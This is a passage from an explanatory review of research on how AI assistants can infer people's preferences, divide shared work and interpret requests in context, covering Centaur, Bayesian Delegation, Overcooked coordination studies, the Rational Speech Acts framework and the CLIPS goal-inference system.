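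Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people expected others to be closer to neutral about risk than those others really were. They didn't themselves measure how well people predict each other's gambles, so it is unclear whether the language models were any worse at this than people are.

Research with newer models has mostly tested how the models themselves choose. In 2024, GPT-4o was about as rational when it simulated a participant as when it predicted one, so these results are weak evidence of how its successors predict people. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that newer models followed expected value more consistently. When models chose against expected value, all but three had calculated it first in at least 93% of cases. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences and often gave rational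 ones in tasks about beliefs. Whether newer models choose more rationally therefore seems to depend on the task.

Even when a model makes human-like choices, it may arrive at them differently. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the purchase sounded like a treat as when it sounded practical. Human shoppers shift in the same direction. According to the theory they tested, this happens because a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. In the ten models where they could measure this, only 26% of model and wording combinations showed both changes. An assistant's own choices are therefore a poor guide to what its user would buy, especially when the price changes.

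### Training a model on human choices

A developer can train a language model on people's choices rather than hope it has already learned how they choose. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice. The resulting model, Centaur, gave a typical probability of about 64% to the choices new participants made, compared with 57% for specialized cognitive models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. It also beat them when a familiar task had a new cover story, and when a slot-machine game had three machines instead of two.

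Several researchers doubt that Centaur achieves this by understanding the tasks. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, and Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did. It also did so on all four tasks when given false instructions to always answer "J". But the remaining text described what participants saw and did, so Centaur could have inferred the task. A harder test left only the sequence of choices, and Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models on two of the four tasks. People's choices evidently follow patterns that a model can use to predict them without a description of the task.

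But such patterns don't explain everything. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on the same data. When they hid what participants saw and what feedback they received, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. All 14 models beat the best untrained model on the kinds of experiment they had trained on, but only three did so on new kinds. This is the more serious weakness, because nearly every situation an assistant faces is new in this sense.

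Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than behaving like them. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play a game with two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%. The machines swapped odds after 50 turns. People usually notice and switch within several turns. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner well, but when it played by itself, it never switched in some runs. A rule that repeats the last choice has the same defect, because it is right on most turns but misses the switch. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur played like people in another slot-machine game, but Namazova and colleagues dispute that result.

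*Centaur: A model without a theory* makes the broader objection that successful prediction isn't explanation. This is a serious problem for learning preferences, though it might not matter to an engineer. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows a person's behaviour perfectly and still can't determine their preferences from behaviour alone, so even perfect predictions from Centaur wouldn't be enough. Centaur might predict that a user will ignore a pension form again without revealing whether the user doesn't want a pension or keeps putting off the form.

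Centaur's training data also don't follow the same person from one experiment to another. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected data from 591 people who each did several tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. The predictions improved slightly, and the improvement depended on giving the model the right person's record. When the model predicted choices involving risk or delay from a record of a different kind of task, the typical probability it gave to the person's actual choice was about 49%, compared with 48% for the best model without this training. An assistant would have longer and more relevant records to learn from, but these results suggest that it shouldn't infer much about a user's taste in one area from their choices in another.

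### Whether preferences are the right target

All these methods are meant to recover a ranking the person already has. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue that AI developers should aim for something else. Zhi-Xuan also works on modelling people, and led the development of SIPS.

One reason for doubt is that people often construct a preference on the spot. In the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, a shopper values a jar of jam like this:

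value = a × quality − b × price

The setting changes a and b, the weights on quality and price. Suppose a fancy jar of jam is 3 points better than the standard one and costs $2 more. In a farm shop, where a and b are both 1, the fancy jar is 1 unit ahead, and with β = 1 the shopper takes it 73% of the time. In a convenience store, a might fall to 0.5 while b stays at 1. The fancy jar is then half a unit behind, and the shopper takes it 38% of the time. An assistant that pools equal numbers of choices from both shops will infer a slight preference for the fancy jar, which is too weak for the farm shop and in the wrong direction for the convenience store.

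Preferences can also be incomplete. A woman who can't decide between spending Saturday with her mother and finishing her novel may not value the two equally. If she did, adding a small bonus to one option, such as a free lunch, would decide it, but for many people it wouldn't. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this. It treats an even split as a tie, so adding a bonus worth half a unit to one option should raise that option's share of choices to 62%.

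What people should get from an assistant depends on its role. A student might choose a finished essay over a hint every time, but a good tutor wouldn't always supply the essay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, including the role of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

The best reply is that assistants would still have to do most of the work of learning preferences under such standards. A good personal assistant is supposed to find out what its particular client wants. Even negotiating the standards requires finding out what the people affected want and combining their answers when they disagree. Better models can also deal with some of the objections. A score can depend on the setting, which would fix the jam example, and a model can leave two options unranked when the evidence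 doesn't support a ranking.

The reply argues convincingly that an assistant needs to learn preferences, but it doesn't show that the assistant should maximize them. It is useful for the tutor to know that the student would rather have the finished essay, but the tutor should still often give the hint.

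## Dividing work without being told

An assistant that knows what someone wants still has to decide which part of the work to do. Suppose two cooks are making a salad and cannot talk. They have to chop a tomato, chop a lettuce, put both on a plate and deliver it. They will finish sooner if each takes one vegetable. But if the tomato is on one side of a long counter and the only knife is on the other, one cook has to pass the tomato to the other to chop. In either case, they need to keep out of each other's way.

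In *Too Many Cooks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) propose Bayesian Delegation as a method for this problem and test it in a simple grid kitchen inspired by the video game Overcooked. Both cooks want the same dish, know the recipe and can see the whole kitchen. The only thing each cook doesn't know is what the other intends to do next.

### Choosing a job

The program lists every way of assigning the cooks to the jobs that they could start now. Each of these assignments is an allocation. With two cooks and two jobs there are four, because the cooks can split the jobs in two ways or work together on either one. After every move, the program updates the probability of each allocation:

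P(allocation | moves) ∝ P(allocation) × P(moves | allocation)

The last term comes from inverse planning. It is high when each cook's moves make sense for the job the allocation gives them. The program includes its own moves in this calculation, as an outside observer would.

Suppose all four allocations start with a probability of 0.25 and the partner steps towards the tomato. That step has a probability of 0.88 if the partner's job is the tomato and 0.12 if it is the lettuce. The program's own last step fits both jobs equally well, so it doesn't change the allocations' probabilities.

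| Program's job | Partner's job | Before | Likelihood of the step | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettuce | Tomato | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Tomato | Tomato | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Tomato | Lettuce | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Lettuce | Lettuce | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The program now assigns an 88% probability to its partner chopping the tomato, but that doesn't determine whether the program should help with the tomato or start on the lettuce. The partner's step looks the same in both cases, so the choice depends on the starting probabilities.

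Bayesian Delegation therefore doesn't start from equal probabilities. It gives zero to any allocation that includes a job nobody can start yet, such as plating a tomato that is still whole. For the others it uses this rule:

P(allocation) ∝ Σ 1 / V(job)

V is roughly the number of steps a job is expected to take. The sum runs over the jobs in the allocation, and a shared job counts once. Suppose each vegetable takes ten steps, with or without help. Splitting the jobs then scores 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2, while sharing one scores 0.1. After the same step by the partner, the program gives 0.59 to taking the lettuce itself and 0.29 to helping with the tomato. If passing the tomato across a counter cut that job to four steps, sharing it would score 0.25, and helping would rank above taking the lettuce.

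The program acts on the single most likely allocation. If that allocation gives the cooks different jobs, the program predicts its partner's route as if everyone else were standing still, and plans its own route around it. If the cooks share a job, the program models a single planner that controls both of them, finds the best joint plan and carries out its own part. This joint planning leads the cooks to pass food over a counter without anyone programming them to. When someone finishes a job or a new one becomes possible, the program calculates new starting probabilities.

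### Where the advantage comes from

Wu and colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation with four simpler methods in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. The table shows the average number of steps to finish, with a limit of 100.

| Method | Two copies | Three copies | With a different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Same starting probabilities, no updating | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
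| Updating from equal starting probabilities | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Never shares a job | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Greedy: takes the quickest job, ignores the partner | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

For two cooks, most of the advantage over the closest alternatives comes from the starting probabilities, which act as a sensible default. The team needs 15 more steps without them, but only about two more without any inference about the partner (theory of mind).

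Inference matters more when the cooks have to agree on an order. They can assemble the salad in three orders, and if a counter divides the kitchen completely, neither cook can finish alone. Programs that never updated often got stuck there, one holding the plate and the other the lettuce, because neither put its item down. Inference also helped more in teams of three, where it saved about seven steps.

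The results with unfamiliar partners are weaker. Bayesian Delegation's lead over the version with equal starting probabilities, 48.3 steps against 48.8, is smaller than the standard error of either figure. The partners were also the other programs in the table, not people. Teams that paired Bayesian Delegation with one of the two programs that couldn't represent a shared job still took about 59 steps.

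The conference version of *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) analyzes ratings from 45 participants, who watched six short scenes and judged how likely each cook was to be doing each job. Bayesian Delegation matched their average ratings better than the other four methods did, but the researchers had tuned β to these ratings. None of the participants cooked with the program, and a program that can recognize what two cooks are doing could still be a poor partner for either of them.

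Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their program can't detect when its own part of a shared job is over. Suppose one cook has to pass both a lettuce and a tomato to the other for chopping. After handing over the lettuce, the first cook could move on to the tomato, since only the partner's work on the lettuce remains.

*Resonating Minds* (Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp, 2021) argues that full Bayesian theory of mind also takes too much computation for cooks who must react in real time. Each of its agents infers what its partner intends and becomes more inclined to do the same thing, without planning a division of labour. A susceptibility parameter controls the strength of this effect, so a highly susceptible agent behaves like a follower. The state of the kitchen then rules out whatever isn't practical. If the partner is standing in front of the plates, for example, the agent fetches a tomato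 instead. In simulations, these teams performed about as well as recent methods with much less computation. Some of what looks like careful coordination may therefore need only quick reactions in a shared space.

Recipes that begin alike cause a different problem. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that helps cook one of 30 meals without knowing which. Ghose and colleagues argue that Bayesian Delegation gives too much weight to steps that many recipes share. Their robot looks ahead for moments when the possible recipes call for different next steps, and tries to have the person act at those moments. If the meal could be a parfait or oatmeal, the robot fetches a spoon, which suits both, and leaves the person to choose between the sugar and the salt. They report that this method identified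 the meal earlier and more accurately than the baselines, including Bayesian Delegation. The method assumes that the person never changes their mind about what to cook.

### Practising with copies, playing with people

Human partners had already exposed a problem with self-play, the usual way of training game-playing agents, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why self-play works in competitive games and can fail in cooperative ones. In their competitive example, the agent makes a move that should earn it 3 points against a perfect opponent, but the human makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative example, the agent makes a move that would earn the team 8 points if the human responded perfectly, but the human makes a mistake and the team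 gets 1.

They tested this in their own version of Overcooked, where players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a neural network to imitate the players. They then trained an agent to cook with this imitation. Sixty people each played with one agent, trained either with the imitation, with copies of itself or with a population of other agents. The agent trained with the imitation scored highest in three kitchens and about as high as the best alternative in the other two. In some kitchens it also did better with people than people did with each other.

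The agents trained without human data had learned rigid habits. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and stood waiting for soup from it while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, such agents relied on everyone walking in the same direction, and kept bumping into a human partner until the person gave way.

People made up for some of this by learning the agents' habits and planning around them, which the imitation could not do. Carroll and colleagues think this is why the difference was smaller with people than in simulation. They also suspect that the imitation was too poor to help much in the two kitchens where the agent trained with it had no clear lead. A rough model of people can be good enough for training an agent but too inaccurate for detailed planning. In simulation, an agent that planned its moves in detail around a slightly wrong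 model of its partner got stuck in loops.

The imitation was more erratic than a trained agent, so practising with it may have helped only because it exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because training with a population of agents hadn't helped. But they conceded that a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss. Later researchers have pursued this idea under the name zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner one has never trained with.

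*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, a method that aims for variety in conventions, the habits partners use to coordinate, such as walking clockwise. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people played with four agents, and only the CoMeDi agent beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner. The evidence is weak (p = 0.045, in one kitchen). Of 5,000 situations that the CoMeDi agent encountered with these players, fewer than half had a convention with a probability above 50%, so an agent often has to act before it can tell which convention its partner follows.

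Training an agent with partners who follow different conventions doesn't prepare it for people who want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained with many different partners, all of whom tried to make onion soup, the most profitable kind. When its human partner, who didn't like onions, was making tomato soup, the agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. The paper proposes adding practice partners with preferences that the game doesn't reward. Researchers then have to guess which preferences real people will have.

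### Planning as one team

When two partners each try to predict the other, the reasoning can go on forever, because what I do depends on what I think you will do, which depends on what you think I will do. Models of shared agency avoid this by having players consider what the team should do. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"* describes a model in which each player imagines the group from an impartial "view from nowhere", as if a single agent controlled everyone. Each player works out the best plan for that agent and then carries out their own part. If both players reach the same plan this way, neither has to think about what the other expects.

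This is a mathematical version of the joint intention that Tomasello and colleagues described. Bayesian Delegation uses it whenever two cooks share a job. Each cook updates its beliefs only from moves that both can see, so the two usually reach similar conclusions about who is doing what.

Kleiman-Weiner's model also infers whether the other player is cooperating at all. In the experiments, anonymous pairs moved around a grid to reach squares of their own colour, and could either make room for each other or compete. People could tell from a single ambiguous move whether the other player intended to cooperate or compete, and quickly did the same. Many pairs settled into roles after a few rounds.

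A team also has to stick to its choice. *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"* tested this in a game where several players had to choose one of several similar targets and hunt it together. In the "Imagined We" model, each player infers what the group intends, as though a single agent controlled all the players. Teams of people and teams using this model both kept performing well, but agents that had simply learned to earn a shared reward did not. Shared interests evidently weren't enough to keep a team on one target.

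Planning as a team doesn't help people choose between two equally good plans. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right. They need a convention, or one of them has to predict what the other will do.

### Staying one step apart

Agents can differ in how far they take that prediction. A level-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings. A level-1 agent assumes that its partner is at level 0 and responds to what such a partner would do. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner is at level 1. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had agents built on the language model Llama 3.3 70B play together at each of these levels.

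In the simplest game, two agents each choose A or B and score 5 points only if their choices differ. They start by picking the same letter. A level-0 agent responds by switching. A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays, and a level-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two level-0 agents therefore both switch and two level-1 agents both stay, so either pair ends up with matching letters again. A level-0 agent paired with a level-1 agent will choose different letters on the next turn.

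When the agents could see only the previous round, every pair whose reasoning depths were one level apart scored the maximum of 75 points over 15 rounds. Every other pair, including those with equal depths, scored zero. In a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen, pairs one level apart took 44 to 51 steps on average, while the others took 84 to 100. Partners' reasoning depths should therefore complement each other.

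An agent doesn't usually know its partner's level, so Mu and colleagues built one that estimates it. The agent predicts the partner's next move once for each of three levels and gives more weight to the levels that have predicted well. In one version, a wrong prediction multiplies a level's weight by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If the three levels start equal and only level 1 is wrong, their shares become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. This agent worked well with partners at any fixed level. But when two copies of a version that always followed the best predictor played the letter game, they adapted in step and scored zero. The version that chose among the levels at random, according to their weights, mostly avoided this problem.

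None of these partners was human, but Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025) tested the idea with people in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*. A medic and a firefighter each chose one of two rooms in a burning building, and the number of people they rescued depended on both choices. In simulation, teams whose members were one level apart again did best. The researchers then paired people with level-1 or level-2 agents and hid the agent's choices from them, so that the people would have to act at level 1. In the final sample of 194, teams scored 0.64 with a level-2 agent and 0.65 with a level-1 agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a perfect partner, a team would have scored 0.86.

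The most likely reason for the failure is that the level-2 agent wrongly predicted its partner's choice at least a third of the time. When Seow and colleagues fitted the model to each person separately, it predicted 80% of choices early in the task. In a simulation that replayed people's recorded choices, the fitted level-2 agents did better in rounds where the partners needed to go to different rooms. People might also have reasoned more deeply than the researchers assumed. Either way, reasoning at the right depth does little to help an agent if it predicts its partner badly.

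Depth also matters less when more than one response works. Mu and colleagues made the agents' choices more random and added a third letter to their game, so that two of the three choices would avoid a clash. Some pairs at the same level then outscored some pairs one level apart. Most office work is closer to this version, since there is usually more than one useful thing to do next.

### From kitchens to software

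Unlike a silent cook, a software assistant can ask how to divide the work. It needs to infer the division only when a question would inconvenience the user more than a wrong guess would. If someone is rewriting the introduction to a shared report, the assistant can check the references without asking, and should stay out of the introduction.

An assistant can also announce its own plans. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a version of Overcooked that uses arrows and icons to show the human player where the AI cook will probably go next. A coding assistant could do the same by listing the files it is about to change, so that the user doesn't have to learn its habits from conflicting edits.

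Bayesian Delegation's starting probabilities are probably the easiest part to borrow. An assistant that keeps a list of the remaining jobs, knows which can be started and prefers to split them would avoid much duplicated work. In the kitchen, a recipe supplies this list. For a report or a program, a language model could suggest one, as it can suggest goals, and the user could correct it.

But the rule for those probabilities counts only the effort needed to finish the jobs. An assistant that followed it would write a proof that a student wanted to attempt. A designer could add a penalty for taking over work that the user wants to do, but the assistant would then have to find out which work that is. The kitchen experiments don't show how to do this, because everyone in them wants only to get the soup made.

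Carroll and colleagues' results also suggest that an assistant trained with a user simulator built from the same language model may pick up habits that work only with that simulator. Trials with real people would reveal this, but the team's score may not show the full problem, because people adapt to the assistant. Some of the stubborn cooks' soups reached the counter because a person had learned to step aside. A fair test would therefore also measure how much users had to change the way they work.

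## Interpreting requests in context

The cooks in these experiments couldn't talk, whereas a user can tell an assistant what to do. But people leave out what they expect the listener to fill in. After a meeting, "Can you send me the slides?" could refer to any slides the listener has, though hardly anyone would wonder which ones the speaker meant.

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in a conversation assume they are cooperating, and therefore expect each other to follow four maxims. Speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more (Quantity), say only what is true (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear and brief (Manner). When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a meaning that would make it cooperative. If someone asks "Is there any coffee left?" and hears "The shop is open until six", the reply is relevant only if the coffee has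 run out. Grice called an inferred meaning like this an implicature.

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, use Grice's maxims to classify unclear instructions. An incomplete instruction breaks the maxim of Quantity, as when someone asks for one key but needs two. An ambiguous one breaks Manner, as when someone says "that door" and there are several. They argue that both are typical of cooperative speakers, who rely on common ground. False or irrelevant instructions more often point to deception or a breakdown in the conversation.

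### Turning the maxims into probabilities

Grice's maxims don't specify how confident a listener should be in an implicature. The Rational Speech Acts framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, does. It consists of three equations, each of which uses the one before. The first describes a literal listener, who considers only whether a word is true of an object:

P_literal(object | word) ∝ P(object) × truth(word, object)

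Truth is 1 if the word applies to the object and 0 if it doesn't. The second equation describes a speaker who chooses words by how well they would inform the literal listener, minus the effort of saying them:

P_speaker(word | object) ∝ exp(β × (ln P_literal(object | word) − cost(word)))

This is the softmax again, with β for how reliably the speaker picks the better word. (Papers on the framework usually write α.) The third equation describes a pragmatic listener, who asks which object would best explain the speaker's choice of word:

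P_listener(object | word) ∝ P(object) × P_speaker(word | object)

The pragmatic listener is therefore doing inverse planning, with words as the actions.

In *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) work through Frank and Goodman's original game. The game has three objects, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants the listener to pick a particular one and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Each object is equally likely to be the target, the model applies no penalty to any word, and β is 1.

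A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of 0.5, but one who hears "circle" is certain. For the blue circle, "circle" is therefore twice as good as "blue". For the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally good. The speaker chooses as follows:

| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
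| Blue circle | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Green square | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

When the pragmatic listener hears "blue", the blue square has a probability of 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.33), or 0.6, and the blue circle has a probability of 0.4. The circle is less likely because someone who meant it would probably have said "circle".

The strength of this inference depends on the other terms. With β = 4, the speaker would hardly ever say "blue" for the circle, and the square's probability rises to 0.89. If "circle" has a penalty of 0.69, perhaps because it is longer to type, the speaker says "blue" half the time for either blue object, and the inference disappears. If the circle was initially twice as likely as the square, a listener who hears "blue" assigns the circle a probability of 0.57, despite the implicature.

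In the speaker's equation, truth corresponds to Grice's maxim of Quality, informing the listener to Quantity, and low effort to Manner. This basic version has no term for Relevance, though later versions add one.

The basic version also has trouble with loose talk. *(RSA)²* (2025) proves that the pragmatic listener in this version always assigns zero probability to a reading that the literal meaning rules out. A user who says "delete everything in this folder" may well expect to keep the file that is open on the screen, but this listener could never conclude that. The paper's remedy is to have the listener also infer the speaker's rhetorical strategy.

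Language models have learned much of this skill from text. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested them on Wavelength, a party game in which a speaker gives a clue to a point on a scale between two opposites. The strongest models understood clues about as accurately as people did, without using the Rational Speech Acts equations. When the models had to choose the clues, adding the equations improved their performance significantly, even compared with step-by-step reasoning. An assistant that already understands words well may therefore gain more from the framework when choosing its own words than when interpreting someone else's. These findings may not carry over to requests whose context is something the person is doing.

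### A request as part of a plan

CLIPS, the program behind the pizza example, handles requests of this kind. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) tests it mainly on maze puzzles. A person wants one of four gems, most of them behind locked doors, and a robot helps by fetching keys and opening doors. Each key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears.

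CLIPS assumes that the person plans for both themselves and the robot, follows their own part and expects the robot to do the rest. The kitchen programs used the same joint planning for shared jobs. At any step, the person may also say part of the plan aloud. To model this, CLIPS randomly selects up to three noteworthy actions, such as picking up a key, from the next steps of the plan. It turns them into a command in a formal notation, for example one that means "you hand me key 1, and key 1 is blue". A language model then estimates how likely a person who meant that command would be to use the exact words the robot heard.

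This speaker is simpler than the one in Rational Speech Acts because it doesn't weigh how the listener would interpret each possible sentence. Both speakers talk about useful things and keep it short.

CLIPS then updates its beliefs using the words and the movements together:

P(plan | words, actions) ∝ P(plan) × P(words | plan) × P(person's actions | plan)

Each plan leads to one goal, so the probabilities of the plans also give the probabilities of the goals.

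In the paper's main example, a person walking through a maze says "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. Both the request and the person's route fit a plan to use Key 2 to reach the yellow gem, so CLIPS picks up Key 2. A program that took the words literally might bring one of the other red keys, Key 1 or Key 4.

A simplified version shows why combining the evidence helps. Suppose a person is equally likely to want any of three gems. They would ask for "the red key" with probability 0.3 if their plan needs one and 0.01 if it doesn't. They would step left with probability 0.88 if the gem they want is on the left and 0.12 if it is on the right. They step left and ask for the red key.

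| Gem | Key needed | Direction | From the words alone | From the step alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Red | Left | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Green | Red | Right | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Blue | Blue | Left | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

Neither the words nor the step identifies the yellow gem, but together they make it the clear favourite.

To choose its next action, CLIPS calculates the expected cost of reaching the goal:

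expected cost of an action = Σ P(plan) × cost of reaching the plan's goal after that action

CLIPS then takes the action with the fewest expected steps remaining. In one puzzle, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. Only one of them, Door 3, leads to both the blue and the green gem. Suppose the person is equally likely to want either gem. If opening Door 3 leaves 10 steps to either gem, and opening the other door leaves 8 steps to one and 20 to the other, the expected numbers of steps are 10 and 14. CLIPS therefore opens Door 3 without having to determine which gem the person wants.

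CLIPS considers the effort needed to reach the person's goal rather than to carry out the literal request. When the person asks for one red key but two red doors block the way, CLIPS fetches two keys. It also considers several possibilities for how much effort each action takes, because people sometimes ask for help with things they could have done more quickly themselves.

### Why the assistant ignores its own actions

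The formula includes the person's actions but not the robot's. An agent using Bayesian Delegation counts its own moves as evidence, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this can mislead an observer who is also helping.

Suppose the robot has waited for three turns while it worked out what the person wanted. Under the joint plan, it would wait with a probability of 0.1 per turn if the person's goal requires its help, and 0.9 if the person can manage alone. If the robot treated its own waiting as evidence about the goal, it would multiply the odds that the person can manage alone by nine on each turn, or by 729 in total. Its own delay would make it almost certain that the person needed no help.

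The robot waited because it was uncertain, so its waiting is not evidence of the person's goal. CLIPS therefore treats its own actions as interventions. It accounts for what they changed, such as a door that is now open, because the person's next move may depend on it, but it doesn't use the actions themselves to infer the person's goal. When CLIPS is used to observe two other agents working together, which Zhi-Xuan also describes, it treats both agents' actions as evidence of their goal.

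### How well CLIPS understood people

The researchers wrote 30 maze problems and 25 problems in a simulated household, where the person might be setting a table or preparing a stew. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", so a helpful robot brings three of each. The table compares CLIPS with versions that used only the words or only the actions. The last column gives the correlation between the goals each model inferred in the mazes and the goals that 100 participants thought likely.

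| Method | Probability of the true goal, mazes | Probability of the true goal, household | Correlation with people, mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Words alone | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Actions alone | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The participants averaged 0.67 on the true goal. Nobody could average 1, because some problems leave several gems equally plausible even after the request. The better guesses also led to shorter plans. Plans based on the words alone took 26% more steps in the mazes and 33% more in the household, and robots that followed the literal instruction took about 50% more in both.

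The maze version used a language model with only 6.7 billion parameters, which was small even then. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues preferred models without later training on instructions or human preferences, because such training tends to make a model's probabilities overconfident. A designer who used a current assistant model instead would have to deal with that overconfidence.

GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model from 2023, assigned the true goal a probability of 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. But it had to read the maze from a picture, so part of its failure may have come from misreading the picture rather than misunderstanding people.

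### Newer language models on similar tasks

Saad and colleagues avoided this problem by describing 16 of the CLIPS mazes as text. They combined the mazes with clear, incomplete and ambiguous instructions to make 20 problems, which they gave to language models and 52 people. GPT-4o identified the person's goal in 85% of the problems when its prompt included seven worked examples and some extra rules. People scored 80%, a difference of one problem, so the two were about level. When the prompt instead had two long walkthroughs, which were close to what the people had received, GPT-4o scored only 50%.

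Reasoning models have narrowed the gap on pictures too. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) showed several models mazes with a person and an assistant, and compared their judgements with those of people. OpenAI's o3 reached a correlation of 0.81, GPT-4o reached 0.36, and the paper's own system, LIRAS, reached 0.78. In LIRAS, a small language model writes the rules and the possible goals as a program, and inverse planning then uses that program to infer goals from actions.

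Neither method was consistently better when the rules were unusual. In one-player mazes where a key could open every door of its colour, o3's correlation was 0.52, compared with 0.75 for LIRAS. But when each key opened a door of a different colour, o3 scored 0.79 and LIRAS 0.74. LIRAS requires less programming than CLIPS, though it still needs an explicit description of the possible actions.

Language models do much worse in cluttered households than in mazes. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 400 written episodes from the HandMeThat benchmark. In each episode, a person does several things towards an unstated goal and then asks for an object, and the model has one attempt to fetch the right one. With two prompting methods, GPT-5 succeeded in 81% and 83% of episodes when the request was unambiguous, but in only 18% when it had to infer the goal from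 the person's earlier actions, and in 7% to 8% when it also had to reason about why the person had chosen those words.

The fall from over 80% to 18% matters most for CLIPS, since its planning component is meant to infer goals from actions. However, the researchers didn't run CLIPS on these episodes, and nobody has shown that it would work with so many objects. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, and its successors may do better.

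### What CLIPS takes for granted

CLIPS compares every goal on a short list, with four goals in the mazes and six to twelve in the household. It also enumerates every command the person might have in mind, and the researchers specified by hand which actions were worth mentioning. They suggest that a language model could propose commands and that CLIPS could concentrate on the most likely goals, as SIPS does.

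*MindZero* (2026) sets a harder test, in which a helper watches someone assemble coloured blocks and must generate its own guesses about the person's goal at every step. The helper has to commit to a guess early enough to be useful, but committing too early to the wrong one can do a lot of damage.

The person CLIPS helped in the experiments was also an ideal partner. The 100 participants only judged finished scenes. The tests of how much CLIPS helped used a simulated person, who followed a joint plan and gave up on the robot only when its behaviour was ten times more likely to be random than helpful. Real users might give up sooner, change their minds or have no plan for the assistant at all.

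Users can also be wrong about what the assistant knows. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) imagines a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to use a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees. The customer had a plan for both of them, but it relied on facts the chatbot didn't have.

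Sikes and Sreedharan tested open-weight models on planning problems with this structure. The models received some of the person's goals and the plan the person expected, and had to infer the remaining goals. The best performer, Qwen3.5-27B, found between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem. It listed all the hidden goals and no others in only 15% to 56% of cases. None of the models asked a question unless told to, and CLIPS can't ask questions.

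### Shorthand between partners

CLIPS also starts afresh with each problem, whereas people who work together develop their own ways of saying things. Psychologists study this by having a speaker describe the same abstract figures to a listener again and again. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a speaker who first says "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after three to six rounds, just "martini". People who didn't hear the earlier rounds often can't follow the shortened descriptions, and speakers seem to allow for this. In a 1992 experiment, speakers who got a new listener after six rounds went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again.

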